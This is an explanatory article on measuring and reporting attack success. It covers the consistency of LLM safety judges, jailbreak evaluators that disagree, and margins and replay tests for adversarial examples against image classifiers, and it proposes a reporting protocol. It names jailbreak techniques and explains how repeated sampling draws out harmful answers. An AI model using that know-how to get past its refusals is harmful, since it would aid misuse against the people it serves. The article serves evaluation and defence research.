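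Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ten-verdict success rate by 15 to 54 percentage points, with the largest drop from 86 to 32 percent. The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as an inflation of single-verdict rates, which contradicts its results section.

The number of prompts is also unclear. The main text refers to ten prompts, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts with five runs each. With five runs on each of ten prompts, a measured rate of 80 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 67 to 89 percent, and the true uncertainty would be larger because runs on the same prompt are not independent. The size of the fall is therefore less certain than its cause.

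Other work finds similar inconsistency in judges of general answer quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, repeating the question 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the most common one. The median was only 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, because most tasks had stable verdicts and a few split almost evenly. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts on clearly harmful or harmless text may be more stable.

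A majority vote is less strict than requiring every verdict to agree. Yagubyan found that matching the majority of all 50 verdicts 95 percent of the time took 11 verdicts on average. For an answer with q = 0.6, 11 verdicts produce a harmful majority 75 percent of the time but are unanimously harmful only 0.4 percent of the time.

Temperature 0 makes judges more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. A judge that is a language model can also have near ties between tokens, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judging among the tasks for which people wrongly assume greedy decoding is reproducible. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeatedly sent harmless prompts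 to two commercial models at temperature 0, the answers matched exactly 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A consistent judge can be wrong

A judge's label is only an estimate of whether an answer is harmful, whereas an image classifier's label is the output under test, so there is no doubt about whether it changed. Having the judge score the same answer repeatedly does not correct a systematic error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that the cheaper judges were highly consistent at temperature 0. But on three of the four essay collections, the best judge agreed with trained human raters no more closely than those raters agreed with each other. The paper concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

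*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to harmful requests. On a balanced subset, four judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign of a correct verdict, because on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and still often wrong.

Another judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals and made the test harder than ordinary use. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but labels them 78 and 22 percent, which is the wrong way round for those counts. False alarms therefore made up more than three quarters of the flagged answers if the counts are correct, but less than a quarter if the percentages are.

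*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results. Mu tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labeled answers, and the best one, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of the first set and 95.2 percent of the second. The HarmBench classifier, whose accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was as low as 45 percent for one combination of model and attack, reached 88.3 percent on Mu's first set. The lack of refusals in *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't explain the whole difference, because Mu's second set also excludes refusals and HarmBench still ranked third there. The two studies also used different attacks and models, and selected their answers differently.

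An attack success rate can look accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. On Mu's second set, people labeled 73 of 330 answers as successful attacks. The figures for the JailbreakBench judge imply that it flagged 85 answers, 55 correctly and 30 wrongly, and missed 18 successful attacks. Its verdicts would give an attack success rate of 26 percent, close to the 22 percent from human labels, even though 48 of them were wrong.

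### The choice of evaluator and the number of attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a trained classifier, and the third uses a Qwen3 model that follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, an existing scoring system.

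| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 percent | 62.7 percent | 2.7 percent |
| DeepInception | 66.0 percent | 0 percent | 37.3 percent |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 percent | 6.7 percent | 52.7 percent |
| Average of all eight | 68.3 percent | 20.0 percent | 26.8 percent |

The low-resource language attack ranked first under the first two methods and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers to this attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers did not refuse the request or help with it. The rankings differ because the methods define success differently, and repeating any of the three evaluations would not resolve the disagreement.

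A scoring system with a threshold can also have near ties. StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0. It gives any other answer two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing, then subtracts 2 from their sum and divides by 8. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer rated 3 and 3 fails with exactly 0.5, while one rated 3 and 4 succeeds with 0.625. A single point on either rating can therefore change the verdict, even if the evaluator always rates the same answer the same way.

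The number of answers each attack could collect also changed the ranking. On one model, an attack that could collect up to 25 answers per request beat another that received only one, by 64 to 32 percent. When both could collect up to five, the second attack won by 66 to 16 percent. The lower limit also gave the first attack fewer starting points for its search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

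Repeated sampling can produce successes without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, all three methods gave a success rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, counting a request as a success if its selected or best-scoring answer passed, the rates were 100, 80 and 50 percent. An informal manual check gave a rate of about 42 percent. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment and do not claim statistical significance.

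Some of that increase could come from the judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, independently of one another, it has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Requiring several verdicts of "harmful" on the same answer would remove many random false alarms, but not those caused by a systematic error.

Requiring success on every new answer is a different test, and it can miss a real danger. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten will almost never do so ten times in a row, but someone who asks ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one. An unreliable attack on an image classifier may fail the one time it is needed, but a person using a language model can often ask again until they get a harmful answer.

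## How should attack success be reported?

The significance of a single success depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A narrow success can disprove a claim that a classifier is robust, yet be useless to an attacker whose image must still fool the classifier after being saved to a file and opened on another computer. One success rate cannot measure both robustness and usefulness to an attacker, and common measures mix the two in different ways.

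### One wrong label disproves robustness

A classifier is robust at an input x with true class y, within a distance budget ε, if

label(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A claim of robustness covers every permitted input, so one permitted input that the model mislabels disproves it, however small the gap. In the earlier case of a linear model whose boundary lies 7.9/255 from an image, a full attack at 8/255 ends with a logit gap of 0.04. An evaluator who counts only gaps of at least 1 would wrongly record the image as robust.

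The main objection to requiring a gap between classes is that it can inflate measured robust accuracy, which is often already too high because attacks miss some adversarial examples. Raising κ, the required gap, can only remove successes, so it can only raise that figure.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) takes the opposite view, arguing that an adversarial example that does not always cause a misclassification cannot indicate a low-quality model. The paper uses the gap to decide which examples are dependable. But a small gap does not necessarily mean the label is unstable. An input with a logit gap of 0.04 can get the same wrong label on every run, in which case it is as good a counterexample as any other.

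Most disputed cases depend on what the robustness claim covers. If it covers only 8-bit images, DeepFool's result at 5.2/255 in the linear example isn't a permitted input, and rounding it restores the original label. The PGD result at 6/255 is permitted and disproves the claim. If the same file gets a wrong label on one GPU and the right label on another, it disproves robustness only for the model running on the first GPU. Disproving a worst-case claim therefore requires a success that is reproducible in a stated setting, but it doesn't require a wide gap.

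### Whether an attack works in use

An attacker wants to know whether an input will still fool the system when it reaches it. If saving the input to a file undoes a narrow success, the attack has failed for this purpose, even if the input was a valid counterexample in memory.

Two models can rank in opposite orders on the two questions. Suppose an attack flips 60 of 100 images on one model, but only 6 of them keep the wrong label after saving. On another model it flips 30, and all 30 keep the wrong label after saving. The first model is less robust in the worst case, but the second is more exposed to an attacker who has to upload a file. An evaluator therefore has to report both how many images flip and how many stay flipped after saving.

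Biggio and Roli make a related argument in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning. They recommend minimum-distance attacks for studying a model's sensitivity, and attacks that maximize confidence within a budget for assessing its security. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the budget. They object that minimum-distance results describe only an average level of perturbation. That is true of a reported average, but the individual distances give a success rate at every budget. Their case for maximizing confidence is harder to answer, because a minimum-distance attack doesn't measure how wide the gap between classes could become.

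Carlini and Wagner also proposed testing defenses with high-confidence adversarial examples, but the printing experiment by Kurakin and colleagues showed that a wide gap only roughly predicts whether an attack will survive processing. To find out whether it survives a particular process, an evaluator has to put the images through that process.

### Robustness to random changes

A third claim concerns changes that nobody chose. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the label stays correct when the change δ is random:

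PR(x) = probability that label(x + δ) = y, with δ drawn from a stated distribution

If every color value in the linear example changes by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255, the resulting shift in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.033. The gap starts at −2, so a flip would take a shift of about 61 standard deviations, and the probabilistic robustness is effectively 1. PGD still flips the image within the same budget, so a model can be almost perfectly robust to random noise without being robust to an attacker.

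Probabilistic robustness suits sensor noise and similar faults, where an operator can accept a small known risk. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents it as a middle ground between training for average performance, which leaves models brittle, and training against the worst case, which can be too conservative. It differs from replaying a saved attack because it is measured by making random changes to the clean image, while a replay starts from the adversarial one.

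Training for one kind of robustness does not always improve the other. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven image collections. In most cases, training on adversarial examples improved both kinds more than the methods designed for probabilistic robustness did. The probabilistic methods kept higher accuracy on clean images but protected less against attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* may show one reason. It gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples, the ones a worst-case evaluation searches for, so that they do not dominate the training.

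### Probability thresholds in Foolbox

Some software already lets an evaluator require more than a changed label. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, has a separate setting, called the criterion, that defines success. The paper *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes five built-in criteria, and the library's later documentation adds confident misclassification. Here t is a threshold the user chooses and K is the number of classes.

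| Criterion | Condition for success | Does it guarantee a wrong label? |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | predicted class is not the original | yes |
| Top-k misclassification | original class is not among the k highest | yes |
| Original class probability | original class is below t | only if t is at most 1/K |
| Confident misclassification | any other class is above t | only if t is at least 0.5 |
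| Targeted misclassification | predicted class is the target | yes |
| Target class probability | target class is above t | only if t is at least 0.5 |

If an attack on a ten-class model counts as a success whenever the original class's probability falls below 0.4, then an output that gives that class 0.35 and its strongest rival 0.25 is a success, even though the model still labels the input correctly. Requiring a wrong class to exceed 0.4 has a similar flaw. A threshold above one half on a wrong class does guarantee a gap. For example, a wrong class with a probability above 0.6 leads every other class by more than 0.2.

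None of Foolbox's built-in criteria directly sets the gap between classes, but Foolbox accepts custom criteria. *Increased-confidence adversarial examples for deep learning counter-forensics* (2020) gives such a rule for detectors that sort images into two classes. An image counts as adversarial only if the wrong class's logit exceeds the original class's by more than a chosen value c. Otherwise, the attack reports a failure.

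The criterion also changes the distance. Foolbox searches for the smallest change that meets the criterion, and Rauber and colleagues define a model's robustness as the average of these smallest changes. In the linear example, requiring a wrong class above 0.6 instead of any misclassification raises the distance from 5.1/255 to 6.1/255. Foolbox requires only misclassification by default, so its default results tend to finish near a tie. For any published result, Rauber and colleagues ask users to state the software version, the inputs, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion and the distance measure.

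### Averages over successful attacks

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, proposed measuring how much noise an adversarial image can tolerate by its probability gap, which is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. In their example, a model labels two altered versions of one picture "ship", both with a probability of 0.6. After JPEG compression at quality 60, the model still labeled the version with the wider gap "ship", at 0.5. It labeled the other "dog", at 0.52, with "ship" down to 0.36. A threshold on the target's probability would have treated the two versions as equal before compression. One pair of pictures is too few to test the measure.

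Luo and colleagues also used two stopping rules with the same attack. Their algorithm keeps changing pixels until it reaches a limit on visible change, so the gap can grow. When they compared how visible the changes were, they stopped each attack as soon as the target class led. The two rules would produce very different gaps, even with the same model and algorithm.

DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019, adopted this gap under the name noise tolerance estimation (NTE) and averages it over the successful attacks:

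NTE = average of (probability of the predicted wrong class − highest other probability)

DEEPSEC also reports the average probability of the wrong class and of the true class, again over successes only.

NTE can understate the margin by which an untargeted attack succeeds, because the runner-up may be another wrong class. If two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.43 and the original class has 0.02, the example adds only 0.02 to NTE, although the gap to the original class is 0.43. A small disturbance might swap the two wrong classes, but the label would still be wrong.

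Averaging only over successes can also give an attack a higher score for failing more often. Suppose an attack flips ten images with a gap of 0.5 and fifty with a gap of 0.02, for an average of 0.1. If it had failed on those fifty, the average would have been 0.5. An evaluator who compares two attacks by NTE may therefore prefer the one that flips fewer images.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) reuses all three averages and treats a higher NTE as a sign of a more vulnerable model. That interpretation holds only if the attack was designed to widen the gap. A minimum-distance attack gives a low NTE even on a model with no defenses.

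Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected more broadly to averages. Security depends on the worst case, but DEEPSEC ranked defenses by their average performance against many attacks. If three attacks succeed on 10, 20 and 90 percent of images, the defense holds 60 percent of the time on average, but an attacker who uses the strongest attack succeeds 90 percent of the time. Some of DEEPSEC's averages also combined different distance measures. Carlini points out that such an average measures performance against an attacker who picks a distance measure at random, then an attack at random.

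Carlini also found that DEEPSEC reported success rates computed from different numbers of images. DEEPSEC created adversarial images using an undefended model, then tested them on defended ones. One attack fooled the undefended model on only 134 of 1,000 images, and its 39 percent success rate against a defense was computed from those 134, which is about 52 successes. Another attack's 16.3 percent rate was computed from all 1,000 images, so it fooled the defense about 163 times despite its lower rate.

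The published rates had no error bars either. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7 percent with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If a second attack varied as much, the difference between single runs of each would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so a 15-point difference could easily be chance. Carlini's own implementation of the method reached 66 percent on the same model, so part of the model's measured robustness came from faulty code.

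### Success at every budget

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a single budget nor an average over successes. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet models. That makes 650 combinations, although the paper gives a total of 815. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting predictions and gradient calculations together.

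For each image, AttackBench records the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded. To get this from a fixed-budget attack, it searches over budgets. The share of images that remain correctly classified at each budget forms a curve, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. Cinà and colleagues compare this area, A, with the area for an imaginary best attack that takes the smallest distance any implementation found for each image:

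optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified. If three correctly classified images have best distances of 1, 2 and 3 levels, then ε₀ is 3 and A_best is 2. An attack that needs 1, 2.5 and 4 levels for the same images has an area of 2.17 up to ε₀, because the image that needs 4 levels stays correctly classified over the whole range. The attack's optimality is 0.83.

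The results show that a success rate means little without a distance. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's version of DeepFool with the L2 distance eventually fooled 98.6 percent of images, but its optimality was 40.6 percent. Decoupling direction and norm, the minimum-distance attack that adjusts its permitted distance after every attempt, had an optimality of 92.9 percent. APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size, had the same optimality, so a fixed-budget attack with a search over budgets can match attacks designed to find the boundary.

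Implementations of the same attack also differed in optimality. With the L1 distance on CIFAR-10, APGD's was 90.9 percent in the original code and 26 percent in the library ART. ART restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before it could try smaller budgets. No implementation reached 100 percent optimality across all the models, so even the best one missed shorter distances that others found.

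AttackBench ranks attacks by distance alone. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller perturbation reduces confidence in the wrong class, but the benchmark counts two results at the same distance equally, even if one has a probability gap of 0.001 and the other 0.3. It assesses the worst case well but does not address reliability.

### A success rate with two settings

The distance budget and the required gap can go into one definition:

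S(ε, κ) = share of attacked inputs on which the attack finds a change of size at most ε that gives a gap of at least κ

At κ = 0, the gap has to be strictly positive so that an exact tie does not count as a success. S(ε, 0) is then the ordinary attack success rate, and plotting it over a range of budgets ε gives the curve that Biggio and Roli recommend. An evaluator has to state whether κ refers to logits or probabilities.

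Suppose a linear model has a dual norm of 100 for every image, and three images start with logit gaps of −1, −2 and −3. A full attack raises each gap by 1.57 at a budget of 4/255, 3.14 at 8/255 and 6.27 at 16/255.

| Budget | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 8/255 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 16/255 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

S can never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. S can also never rise as κ grows. These two rules give a simple test for faulty attacks. Carlini noticed that in one of DEEPSEC's tables, an attack on MNIST succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with a limit of 0.2.

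One run of a gap-maximizing attack at a fixed budget fills in a row of such a table, because the evaluator can count the images whose gap reaches each κ. A minimum-distance attack run with a fixed κ fills in one column. On a neural network, these values are lower bounds, since a better attack might succeed on more images. AttackBench already intercepts every query to the model, so similar software could record the distance and gap of every input an attack tries and fill in many cells from one run.

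Counting the wide gaps from a minimum-distance attack run with κ = 0 gives misleading numbers, because the count does not measure S(ε, κ) for any larger κ.

### Two attacks on the same hundred images

An invented example shows how large that error can be. Two attacks run on the same 100 correctly classified images, each with a budget of 8/255, and both flip the same 60. The evaluator then counts how many results have a probability gap of at least 0.1.

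| | Minimum-distance attack | Fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images flipped | 60 | 60 |
| Gap of at least 0.1 in that run | 5 | 48 |
| Gap of at least 0.1 when the attack has to reach it | 47 | 48 |

A histogram of the first minimum-distance run would show 55 of the 60 successes close to a tie. Those narrow gaps result from the attack's stopping rule and are not evidence that the model almost withstood the attack. The fixed-budget attack produces a much wider gap on 48 of the same images within the same budget. When the evaluator reruns the minimum-distance attack on the same model with a required gap of 0.1, it reaches that gap on 47 images.

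The rerun does not replace the first run. An evaluator who counted only the rerun's 47 successes would report a robust accuracy of 53 percent, but perturbations within the budget make the model mislabel 60 images, so the correct figure is at most 40 percent.

Real networks show a similar pattern in the ranking of classes. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, attacked 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures on four networks. They counted how often each attack pushed the original class out of the top K, for values of K from 1 to 100. In almost every case DeepFool merely swapped the top two classes, and it never pushed the original class below third place. They summarize each attack by the area under its curve, which is larger when the attack pushes the original class further down:

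| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack both score 0.02 on every network, so their scores can't be used to tell which network is more robust. Mopuri and colleagues attribute DeepFool's result to its design. These two attacks do not enforce the L∞ perturbation limit that the others had, but neither benefits from a larger perturbation.

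*Evaluation of Neural Networks Defenses and Attacks using NDCG and Reciprocal Rank* (2022) proposes other rank-based scores and calls an attack strong if it leaves the adversarial predictions far from the correct ones. DeepFool is weak by that definition because it does not push the original class far down the ranking. It was not designed to do that, and its successes still show that a model is not robust.

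### A reporting protocol

The following list covers the worst-case claim and the reliability claim. Items marked "established" are already part of published guidance or common practice. Items marked "precedent" are used in some studies or competitions but aren't routine. Items marked "proposed" are inferences from the evidence on stopping rules, rounding and hardware, and no standard in this field has yet adopted them, as far as the works discussed here show.

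| Item to report | Status |
|---|---|
| Norm, budget ε, attack settings and software version | Established |
| Whether permitted inputs are 8-bit images or any real values | Precedent |
| Stopping rule, and the gap the attack was trying to reach | Proposed |
| S(ε, 0), at several budgets where possible | Established |
| S(ε, κ) at a stated κ, from an attack that aims for κ | Proposed, with precedents for κ |
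| Distribution of gaps among successes, not only the average | Proposed |
| Number of near misses, and the gap that defines them | Proposed |
| Replay after saving the input in its normal file format | Precedent |
| Replay in a second hardware or software environment | Precedent |
| Unresolved cases, in a separate row | Proposed |
| Number of inputs, number of runs and confidence intervals | Established |

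κ should depend on the disturbance the input has to withstand. In a two-class model, a probability gap of 0.1 is a logit gap of 0.2, which is enough to withstand worst-case 8-bit rounding in the linear example. A report that compares models by their probability gaps also has to describe their calibration.

A report should also state its cutoff for near misses. These are the images to try next with a stronger attack, and they count as failures in the success rate until an attack flips the predicted class.

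Unresolved cases are exact ties and inputs whose label differs between environments. The verification competition VNN-COMP now has a similar category for counterexamples that miss by a tiny amount. If an evaluator counts unresolved cases as successes or failures, the success rate depends on which computer ran the evaluation last.

Here is the invented example as a full report. The second environment runs the model in 16-bit arithmetic, and the fixed-budget attack changes pixel values by whole levels. The brackets give 95 percent Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 100 percent.

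| | Minimum distance, κ = 0 | Minimum distance, κ = 0.1 | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and budget | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 8/255 |
| Stopping rule | smallest change that flips the label | smallest change with a gap of 0.1 | 200 steps, widest gap kept |
| Images attacked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Runs per image | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S(8/255, 0) | 60 percent (50–69) | not measured | 60 percent (50–69) |
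| S(8/255, 0.1) | not measured | 47 percent (38–57) | 48 percent (38–58) |
| Probability gap of successes: 10th percentile, median, 90th percentile | 0.001, 0.01, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.05, 0.42, 0.83 |
| Near misses | 5 images flip between 8/255 and 9/255 | not measured | 7 images with a gap between −0.1 and 0 |
| Saved file: wrong label in both environments | 21 | 46 | 59 |
| Saved file: original label in both environments | 36 | 1 | 0 |
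| Saved file: unresolved | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of successes that survive both replays | 35 percent (24–48) | 98 percent (89–100) | 98 percent (91–100) |

A minimum-distance attack keeps going past the budget until the label flips, so it has no near misses in the usual sense. For this attack, the near misses in the table are the images it flipped just outside the budget.

If any real-valued image is permitted, robust accuracy is at most 40 percent on the attacked images. If only 8-bit images are permitted, it is 40 percent in one environment and 41 percent in the other in the fixed-budget column, because of the one unresolved image. All 100 attacked images were correctly classified at the start, so if the model gets 90 percent of ordinary test images right, its robust accuracy over the whole test set is 0.9 × 40, or 36 percent.

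The choice of attack matters far more than these figures suggest if the attacker has to send a file. Both attacks flip 60 images, but only 21 of the minimum-distance results survive both replays, compared with 59 of the fixed-budget ones. The difference between 47 and 48 percent is far too small to rank the attacks. Because both attacks ran on the same images, a fairer comparison would count the images that reached the required gap under only one attack. It would also repeat the runs if either attack starts from random points.
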